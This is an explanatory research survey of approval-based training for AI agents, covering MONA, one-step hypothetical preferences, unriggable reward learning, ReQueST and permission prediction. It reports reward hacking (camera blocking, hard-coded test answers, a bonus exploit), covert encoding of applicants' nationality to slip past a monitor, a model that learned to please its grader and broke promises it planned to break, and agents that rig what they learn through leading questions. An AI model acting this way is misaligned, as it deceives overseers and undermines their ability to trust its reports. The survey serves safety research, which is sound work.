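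Lindner thinks the rating model probably helped. The researchers told it to judge only correctness, but it seems to have favoured comprehensive tests too, and they did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. They also told the agent to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. The experiment shows that the hack can arise and that MONA can prevent it, but gives little evidence of how well MONA would train a competitive coding agent.

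The loan data make cheating easy to measure. The applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

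The ordinary agent covertly encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. Two otherwise identical applicants, one Welsh and one English, each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described the Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio but warned that the English applicant had very little disposable income.

The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded it covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

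Camera Dropbox takes place on a four-by-four grid and allows up to 50 moves. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score again. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original project's published data:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
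|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect supervisor | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues report that in one of their three ordinary training runs with a neural network, the agent never learned to block the camera. They also started MONA training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and the agent unlearned the habit. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

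They also used the grid to test a supervisor who makes random mistakes. A very noisy supervisor made the strictly one-step agent incompetent, but training the agent to look several moves ahead restored good performance. Lindner put the workable range at roughly five to fifteen moves, beyond which the hacking returned. Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test, because a real supervisor's mistakes may consistently favour the same bad actions.

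### Keeping results out of the approval

Reward hacking can return when a supervisor checks how an action turns out before approving it, even though the check might seem to improve the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the reward from that decision as approval for the summary. Hacking returned even though the training was still short-sighted. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy picked up the signal.

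Approval under MONA therefore has to reflect how good an action looks beforehand. The supervisor can still put great effort into judging this, such as by commissioning research or asking the agent to explain its plan. Using a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and push up the approval without the supervisor knowing why.

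In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah repeat the rule that approval must not depend on real consequences. In the discussion below the post, Shah allows an exception for agents that use a computer. The supervisor could see the screen immediately after each action, which seems safe to Shah and would catch simple errors such as clicking the wrong link.

### Tricks that fit in one step

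MONA does not prevent an agent from deceiving its supervisor within a single step. For example, a chatbot can flatter a user to get a better rating in just one reply. In the programming environment, some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer for each test instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code, which is separate from MONA.

The authors reply that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less damage. An agent has fewer ways to mislead people with one action than with a long plan, which can lead to situations so unfamiliar that people no longer know what to look for. As with approval-directed agents, this argument depends on how much one step can include. Lindner recommends the largest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. The developer has to estimate that size,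 and it may be uncomfortably small for a very capable agent.

Another objection, which Filan takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that a trick can fool the supervisor even when they only imagine its result. Suppose an agent writes the opening paragraph of a book. The supervisor imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it would sell because it was effective propaganda. The approval then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though the agent receives no later reward.

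Lindner accepts that this can happen but thinks training is unlikely to find such plans. Filan points out that the method fails when the supervisor foresees the good-looking result but not how the agent would get it. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees both the result and the route objects. Lindner expects such partial foresight to be uncommon, though he agrees that a prediction market could produce it. The three experiments don't show how often people forecast results without understanding their causes.

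### Good plans that look bad

Like approval-directed agents, agents trained with MONA can miss excellent actions that the supervisor doesn't appreciate. An example from the MONA paper is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn this move, because people would probably have rated it poorly in advance.

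Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it sounds. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators seemed to grasp some of its purpose. Filan finds certain AI opening moves harder to appreciate, but their purpose often becomes clear after only about ten more moves. A panel of experts with time to explore the position might approve many moves that none of its members would have thought of.

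Lindner makes the same point about research. He often recognises good proposals that he would not have come up with himself, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. The paper makes this argument mathematically. Suppose the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn by taking over after the action. An agent that perfectly maximises immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose something better than the expert would.

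That guarantee covers only the measured reward and assumes accurate forecasts. It shows that MONA can do better than imitating the supervisor, but not by how much. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. The experiment would directly measure how much performance is lost by training this way, since the result of a Go game is never in doubt.

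### Replacing the perfect supervisor

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a program that could already do the task properly. Heath replaced it with a learned supervisor made of two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to hacking. The agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second.

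In the best run with a learned supervisor, Heath observed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect supervisor. Heath attributes the gap to too little training rather than to renewed hacking. That run used 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Heath also warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may mean only that the learned supervisor was too weak to teach the agent anything.

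The comparison changes both the supervisor and the amount of training, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each. Most of Heath's configurations also had only a single run. Longer training might restore the intended behaviour, or it might give the agent enough skill to start hacking. MONA is also meant for cases where the supervisor can't recognise a hack, but Heath's second model, which acted as the supervisor, had learned from examples of hacking.

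### Learning to please the grader

Even if approval rewards the right actions, an agent may learn to do whatever earns a high score rather than what the supervisor wants. These two motives look the same in training as long as the scores reflect the supervisor's wishes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

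The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. If each copy leans towards the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the users'. They did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

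The method was applied to four successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, all before safety training. When the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, the model sided with the grader more at later stages, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, which suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

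A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then got a task that it could complete only with that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
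|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. It mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though, according to its documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less consistent on some evaluations. The researchers also tested a separate model, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

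Højmark and colleagues did not test MONA, and o3's training rewarded outcomes rather than forecasts. But approval given in advance is also a score, and an agent can learn to pursue it for its own sake. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but it doesn't determine whether the agent acquires this motive. An agent that cares only about approval could behave well throughout training, then differently once it believed that nobody was rating it or that the rater cared about something else.

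More varied training examples may not solve this. An agent that correctly predicts what each rater wants will still score well, so training won't push it to change. A developer would need to test the trained agent separately, for example by changing its beliefs about the rater and checking whether its behaviour changes.

The broken promises also affect approval, because a supervisor who relies on one when approving a plan has approved something the agent does not intend to do. In one transcript, the late model planned to promise that it would never use the tool and then to use it anyway, and it did both.

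## Asking about situations that have not happened

With MONA, the supervisor rates steps that the agent takes during training. Some actions are too dangerous to try even in training, and some situations are too rare to come up there. A hypothetical question avoids both problems because the action or situation it describes need never occur. The supervisor states whether they would approve of the action instead of making a live decision about it.

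Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used hypothetical questions to define what a person prefers. Researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind used them to train a reward model with a method called ReQueST.

### One-step hypotheticals

People have few of their preferences in mind at any one time. While writing *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong was thinking about how to explain an idea, not about politics, music or his own safety. A question about any of these would have brought his opinion to mind at once.

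Armstrong defines a hypothetical as a possible short intervention that makes a person think about something and judge it. It could be a friend's question, an email or an item on a television in the background. The person doesn't have to answer.

The intervention triggers a mental model and a judgement. The mental model, *M*, consists of the few properties the person is considering and the values they could take. The judgement, *J*, compares two states within that model. *J*(*s*₁, *s*₂) is positive if the person prefers *s*₁ and negative if they prefer *s*₂, and its size is the strength of the preference. Swapping the two states reverses the sign. *J* is undefined for most pairs of states because the person isn't thinking about them.

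Now take all the short interventions that could reach the person within some period, such as a week, on condition that each would be the first in that period. Armstrong's central object is the map *f* from each of these interventions to what it would trigger:

> *f*: intervention → (*M*, *J*)

On the shared drive, one intervention might be the question "May I delete folders that nobody has opened for a year?" The supervisor then has in mind a model with two properties, age and free space, and judges deletion to be better. If the agent instead asks "May I delete Maria's interview recordings?", the supervisor's model contains a colleague and her work, and the supervisor judges deletion to be worse. If the recordings are in a folder that nobody has opened for a year, these are opposite judgements of the same deletion. The map *f* includes both, and someone still has to decide how to reconcile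 them.

The intervention has to be brief so that the AI system reflects the person's values without changing them. An hour-long presentation on the cost of storage might persuade the supervisor to delete almost anything. The intervention also has to be the first in its period, because ten earlier questions about wasted space would affect the answer to the eleventh. Armstrong suggests a period as long as a week because people are often too busy to reflect, and a week gives them some times when they can.

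These conditions make *f* impossible to measure in full. Only one intervention can come first in any week, so every other value of *f* describes something that didn't happen. Armstrong therefore wants the AI system to estimate most of the answers without asking for them. He wants answers close to a first reaction, unlike Christiano, who imagines a supervisor thinking for hours.

A "one-step" question is one that is new to the person being asked. Armstrong's examples include unfamiliar philosophical thought experiments and whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. To answer, the person takes one step beyond their everyday judgements but doesn't have to become wiser or better informed first.

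### Pricing a violin

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines a person deciding how much they would pay for a small violin, and an AI system that knows how the person would answer every version of the question at every time of day. These answers vary widely, with a mean price of about 5.5 in an unspecified currency.

However, the prices follow a pattern. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they also change when the question accurately describes the violin as handmade. The evening has the fewest prices, so Armstrong suggests giving the evening prices more weight, which raises the average slightly. For example, if eight morning prices average 4.5, eight midday prices average 5.5 and four evening prices average 7.5, the mean of all 20 is 5.5, but counting each time of day equally gives about 5.8.

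The right figure depends on whether the person is more truly themselves in the morning or the evening, and on whether they value handmade things or just react warmly to the word "handmade". Arithmetic can't answer either question. Armstrong would consult the person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone who often regrets what they buy in the evening might want their morning prices to count for more.

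In practice, an agent could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. It could still learn the person's habits from other purchases. Suppose this person generally offers 20% more in the evening and 10% more for objects described as handmade. If they offer 6.6 one evening for the violin when it is described as handmade, the agent can estimate that they would offer 6.6 / (1.2 × 1.1), or 5.0, in the morning without that description. This estimate assumes that people's habits carry over from one object to another.

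Armstrong describes any answers after the first one or two as tainted. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually expect their opinions to improve as they think. This objection matters for approving actions because, in the shared drive example, the supervisor's first reaction was to approve, but they would have refused after more thought. Relying on first reactions limits the agent's influence but discards much of what the supervisor would have worked out by thinking longer.

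### Preferences that the question creates

An answer to a hypothetical question may not reveal a preference at all. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that a person might answer the Neanderthal question at random and later invent reasons for the answer in order to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that one-step hypotheticals would partly reveal hidden preferences and partly force a choice. He expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, and to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he considers the pattern of contradictions useful information.

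Armstrong also said that later rationalising isn't a problem here, because nobody plans to carry out all these interventions. That reply works for answers the AI system only estimates, but the system needs some real answers to estimate well, and a supervisor who gave one of those at random might go on defending it. A correct estimate can also be unhelpful, because the system could perfectly predict a yes to one wording and a no to another when the supervisor had no settled preference.

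A third commenter doubted the rule that swapping two states reverses the sign of the judgement, because a person may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong answered that such preferences are conditional, so the day is part of what the person is judging. The commenter agreed that this was an improvement but pointed out that the condition had been easy to miss. An AI system built on the same theory might miss others. For instance, a supervisor who says that clean-ups are fine might object to one just before an audit, but not have thought of audits when answering.

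Armstrong later proposed combining many small judgements of this kind into a single account of what a person wants. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, because the AI system has to infer the person's mental model as well as their yes or no. If a supervisor agrees to delete "old" files, the agent has to work out whether "old" means unopened for a year or replaced by a newer version. In the comments, the post's author adds that people sometimes say foolish things about far-off situations to protect their self-image.

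### Choosing questions to get a convenient answer

An agent that chooses its own questions may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that are still learning their goal while acting on it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Such an agent does better if it learns that its supervisor wants something easy to achieve, so it has a reason to ask questions that lead to that conclusion.

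The researchers call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected result of learning. Let *π* be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, including questions. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let *R̄*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The condition is:

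> Σ P(*h* | *π*) · *R̄*(*h*), summed over all histories *h*, is the same for every policy *π*

The same must hold from any point partway through. The agent can still learn a lot, but it can't expect any choice of question to move the average in a particular direction.

A leading question breaks this condition. Suppose the agent on the shared drive has to learn whether the supervisor wants it to free as much space as possible or to delete only files it has checked. It can score 10 under the first goal but only 1 under the second, because checking is slow. It adopts whichever goal the supervisor names. Suppose also that the supervisor says "space" 30% of the time when asked a neutral question, and 80% of the time when asked "You just want the space back, don't you?"

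| Question | Average goal learned | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 space + 0.7 care | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 |
| Leading | 0.8 space + 0.2 care | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 |

The average goal depends on the question, so the process is riggable, and the agent asks the leading question. It would do so even if this annoyed the supervisor and lowered the score by one point under either goal, since 7.2 is still more than 3.7. The agent would then accept a certain loss under both goals to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

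The agent can avoid the problem by treating the answer as evidence about something the question can't change. Suppose the supervisor made up their mind beforehand, with a 30% chance that they want space. Supervisors who want space always say so, and five in seven of those who want care also say "space" when asked the leading question, so the chance of hearing "space" is 80%, as before. An agent that knows this raises its probability that the supervisor wants space only to 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, when it hears "space", and lowers it to zero when it hears "care". On average its probability is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.3, the same as with the neutral question, so the agent no longer gains anything by asking the leading one.

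Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable, because what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. But if a hypothetical question creates the supervisor's preference, there was no earlier fact for the agent to learn.

Unriggability is a weaker condition, and an agent can satisfy it and still misbehave. In the researchers' example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. Either way, there is an even chance that it ends up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

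The researchers also trained agents in a small grid where a robot asks its parents which career to pursue. Money is worth 10 if the right career is banking, a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine, and each move costs 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts whatever the first parent it asks says, with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They counted the mother's answer as correct:

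| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each parent, with equal chances | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

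The case most troubling for a supervisor is the one where both parents would say "doctor." The ordinary agent can predict this answer, but under the rules it can count banking as half likely until it hears the answer. It therefore does better by its own measure if it never asks. An office agent with a similar flaw might avoid asking about backups because the answer would mean more work.

The other agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the goal by what people would have said under conditions the agent doesn't control. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent told to pursue whatever people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what people would have written. Christiano's remedy for manipulation works in much the same way.

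This remedy makes it harder to correct the agent. The researchers warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. A supervisor who wants to keep correcting the agent has to accept some risk that it will influence those corrections.

### How ReQueST works

In the discussion of Armstrong's agenda, a commenter proposed finding all the reasonable ways to generalise from people's answers, constructing cases where those generalisations lead to different answers, and asking people about them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, which does something similar for reward models. The paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train so that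 it kills one person instead of several. A supervisor who counts lives and one who refuses to cause a death agree about nearly every ordinary train journey, so the system can tell them apart only by asking about a case that almost never happens.

The method has six steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on recordings, so that it can predict what follows from each action.
2. Use that model to synthesise short behaviours that no agent has carried out.
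3. Have the supervisor label each step of these behaviours as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train the reward model on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the supervisor is satisfied with the reward model.
6. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The reward model estimates the probability of each label, multiplies it by a fixed reward for that label, and adds the results. In the navigation test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the model estimates that a step is 70% likely to be good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.7 + 0 − 1, or −0.3. The agent therefore tends to avoid the step even though it is probably good.

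To synthesise a behaviour *τ*, ReQueST searches for the one with the highest value of

> *J*(*τ*) + *λ* · log *p*(*τ*)

Here *J*(*τ*) measures how useful the supervisor's labels would be (it is unrelated to Armstrong's *J*), and *p*(*τ*) is how likely the behaviour is under the environment model. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two. The search can produce scenes that make no sense to the supervisor when *λ* is zero, and may miss the unusual cases most worth asking about when *λ* is very high.

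ReQueST uses four versions of *J*, and each produces a different kind of behaviour. The shared-drive examples are illustrative.

| What the search looks for | Why it is useful | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | The label is likely to change the reward model's predictions | Deleting an old draft of a contract still in use |
| Highest predicted reward | Reveals bad behaviour that the model wrongly scores as good | Wiping the drive, if the model has learned only that free space is good |
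| Lowest predicted reward | Adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data | Deleting the payroll records |
| Greatest novelty | Covers situations unlike any the supervisor has labelled | Merging two teams' folders |

To measure uncertainty, the researchers train four neural networks on the same labels and look for behaviours on which the networks' predictions differ most. To measure novelty, they calculate a behaviour's average distance from those that already have labels.

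Searching for plans with high predicted rewards can turn up harmful ones that an approval-directed agent might choose. ReQueST runs this search before deployment and shows the results to the supervisor, whose labels can correct the reward model's mistakes. But if the supervisor also thinks a harmful plan is good, their label will confirm the model's high rating.

### Tests with simulated supervisors

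Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST using a program as the supervisor, with no human participants. The program labelled every step correctly according to a known reward function.

In the navigation task, an agent in a square has to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. In training it starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner, near the trap. The comparison methods collected feedback only on places the agent had visited in training, so they never learned about the trap.

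| | ReQueST | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states recognised | 100% | None |
| Failure rate of the deployed agent | Never entered the trap | 75% |

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a DeepMind blog post by Leike and Reddy (2019), shows that ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 0.9 to zero as the number of questions grew. Its success rate fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent sometimes avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

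The second task was a racing game in which the system received only an overhead image of the track. The agent earned reward for each new patch of road and lost some for driving on grass. According to Leike and Reddy, ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Its questions showed the car taking a bend, leaving the road as fast as possible, slowing down at the road's edge and standing still. Removing low-reward behaviours, such as leaving the road, from the questions hurt performance most, because the ordinary data contained few unsafe examples.

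The navigation result shows what hypothetical questions can do under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the environment model by hand and allowed questions about the agent at any point on the map. They also chose the starting points so that the agent would not encounter the trap in ordinary experience. ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods when the agents started the test in the same corner where they had trained.

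Realism mattered more in the racing game, where the best results came from behaviours that were possible under the environment model. Reddy and colleagues note that people may find unrealistic clips hard to interpret and label. Experiments with a simulated supervisor can't measure how serious that problem is.

### Human labellers and blurry apples

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with human contractors. The agent moved through a 3D arena from a first-person view and tried to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

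Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena and trying not to fall. The researchers trained the environment model on these recordings. A contractor then watched 700 synthesised clips and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, which took only ten hours. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the other 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

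| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than the standard agent |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | Over 900 in training, at best |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of the test episodes |

All the falls in ReQueST's training data were mistakes contractors made while recording. Removing the recordings that contained falls made no significant difference to the deployed agent's safety. The agent still learned from the labels to stay away from the edge, even though its environment model was trained without any falls.

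In another version, the distance between two blocks set the agent's reward, so an agent could increase its reward by pushing them apart. The standard agent did this and hardly ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

Poor image quality hindered both the agent and the people labelling the clips. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The researchers told contractors to draw a value of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening.

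The final agent also exploited a reward that no person had checked. The researchers had added a bonus for eating an apple. A program awarded it when the predicted reward rose near an apple and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly without eating anything, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

Rahtz and colleagues say that the method depends on people recognising unsafe or nearly unsafe behaviour. A person can see an agent approaching a cliff, but gets no warning before a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor drops the cup. A future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways nobody recognises. The researchers also chose some settings by running agents in the real arena, which would defeat the purpose if the arena were dangerous.

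### Letting the supervisor create the situations

Later methods mostly change who or what creates the hypothetical situations. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) kept the learned environment model but asked for choices between pairs of behaviours. In robotics, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also generates new surroundings for the robot. It samples several reward functions that might be correct and searches for pairs of paths that those functions would rank differently.

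*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ReQueST with a method in which a person creates the situations. The person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, both on the road and deliberately off it. The system then shows the person pairs of clips from these drives, and the person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which they prefer.

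ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing to create each clip. Its best agent required 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting, while the person driving needed five minutes in total. The human drives were also more varied (25.6 versus 14.4 on a measure of diversity). With the same type of labels, agents trained on the human drives earned somewhat more reward, but the evidence for a difference was weak (*p* = 0.06), and the two methods kept the car off the grass about equally well.

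The safety answers made a clearer difference. An ordinary preference for one clip trains the reward model to favour it with a probability of 0.75, while a preference based on safety trains it to do so with a probability of 1. The reward model therefore fits the safety preferences more closely. The resulting agent spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on preferences alone, but it drove more cautiously and earned less reward than the best of those agents.

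Mistakes about pairs with at least one unsafe clip did much more damage than other mistakes. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the agent still mostly stayed on the road. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the agent still worked to some extent at 10% but failed beyond 15%. One person supplied most of the answers and a second repeated some of the labelling, so the study provides little evidence of how often supervisors in general make such mistakes.

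*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses no environment model. Two language models discuss a task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the lockdown and hospital capacity. EARS creates imagined outcomes by picking feature values at random, without checking whether they could occur together, and collects preferences between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, which makes them easier to compare. The preferences determine each feature's weight in the reward function.

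The researchers compared EARS with asking a language model to write the reward function directly from the same description of the objectives. On one version of a task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient, they measured how closely each method's ranking of possible courses of treatment matched the intended order, where 1 is perfect agreement. EARS scored 0.85 and the direct request scored 0.27. EARS also did better in most of the other comparisons, but worse on one version of a traffic task.

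A language model or a program answered all the questions in these tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about outcomes that may be physically impossible. An official could easily say they prefer very few critical cases and no lockdown to many cases and a strict lockdown. It is less clear what an official who believes lockdowns reduce cases should say about a strict lockdown with many cases and a lax one with few, if they can't imagine how either outcome could happen.

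## Predicting the answer from past decisions

A system can learn from each answer a supervisor gives, whether to a hypothetical question or an approval prompt. With enough examples, the system may be able to answer the next prompt in the supervisor's place. The agent chooses its action first, unlike an approval-directed agent, and a separate program then predicts whether the supervisor would approve it.

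### Learning from one person and from similar people

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this on decisions about personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests such as booking a flight and saw which data the assistant would pass to which tool. For each item they chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, or never share. No real data was shared, so the answers show only what participants said they would approve.

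About 85% of people gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or smart homes, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. Different people's answers were also similar, so one person's answers give some information about another's.

The system combines two predictors. The first is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives a description of the person (age group, education, attitudes to AI and privacy) and a list of their past decisions. It predicts whether the person would answer yes or no to a new request and outputs a confidence level.

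The second predictor uses collaborative filtering, a technique often used to recommend films. It represents each person and each request as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until they fit the known answers. To make a prediction, it multiplies the person's numbers by the request's, adds up the results and predicts yes if the total is high enough. It can't predict answers to a type of request that nobody has answered.

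The researchers combined the two by putting the second predictor's most confident recommendations into the language model's prompt. Adding the less confident ones made the results worse. The language model tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only questions it had not trained on. It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Of its yes predictions, 92.8% were correct (precision), and it predicted yes for 85.2% of the requests people allowed (recall). The language model alone reached 84.4% accuracy and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so combining them helped only a little.

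### Errors per 1,000 requests

Participants allowed 69.3% of the requests in this test. At that base rate, a person would allow 693 of every 1,000 requests and refuse 307. The full system wrongly approves 15.2% of the 307, or about 47, and wrongly refuses 14.8% of the 693, or about 103. The same calculation for smaller amounts of history gives:

| Method | Accuracy | False approvals per 1,000 | False refusals per 1,000 |
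|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 69.3% | 307 | 0 |
| System with no past decisions | 66.9% | 94 | 238 |
| System with decisions from 1–4 past queries | 77.7% | 78 | 145 |
| System with decisions from 4–16 past queries | 85.1% | 47 | 103 |

Without any history, the system is less accurate than approving everything, but it makes far fewer false approvals. The first one to four queries raise its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mainly by reducing false refusals.

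These counts depend on how often a person refuses requests. If a person refused half of all requests and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 76 false approvals and 74 false refusals. About 15% of the system's approvals would then be wrong, compared with 7% in the test.

The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong, and leave 741 to the person. If it decided those 741 as well, it would get about 82% of them right.

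The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time". When the assistant requested data it needed, 33.8% of answers were "always" and 10.7% were "never", so the test excluded more than half of these answers. The accuracy figures therefore cover only requests for which people were willing to set a permanent rule, and these are probably easier to predict.

Accuracy also varied widely between people and was only 49% for one participant. This person generally shared data about travel, health and their smart home but refused to share data about shopping, finance and social life, and the system applied their habits from one group of topics to the other. The system was also too cautious with some sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants had allowed.

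A longer history doesn't necessarily help a system notice when it lacks an answer. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that agents with more of the user's history asked fewer unnecessary questions but didn't get better at asking for information that only the user could supply. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked for 33.6% of this information with less history and 21.2% with more.

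Past choices may also show what a person prefers without showing what they would let an agent do. A record of someone's coffee orders, for example, may reveal which brand they would choose but not whether the agent may pay for it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

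### Permissions that depend on other permissions

The system above predicts each decision separately, so it could allow an agent to delete files in a folder while refusing it access to the folder. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) presents a method, PATH, that prevents this. PATH arranges permissions in a hierarchy in which a specific permission requires one or more broader ones, called its parents.

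For each permission *j*, a neural network estimates *q*ⱼ, the probability that the person grants it if they have already granted everything above it. PATH then calculates the overall probability *p*ⱼ:

> *p*ⱼ = *q*ⱼ × the product of *p* for all of *j*'s parents

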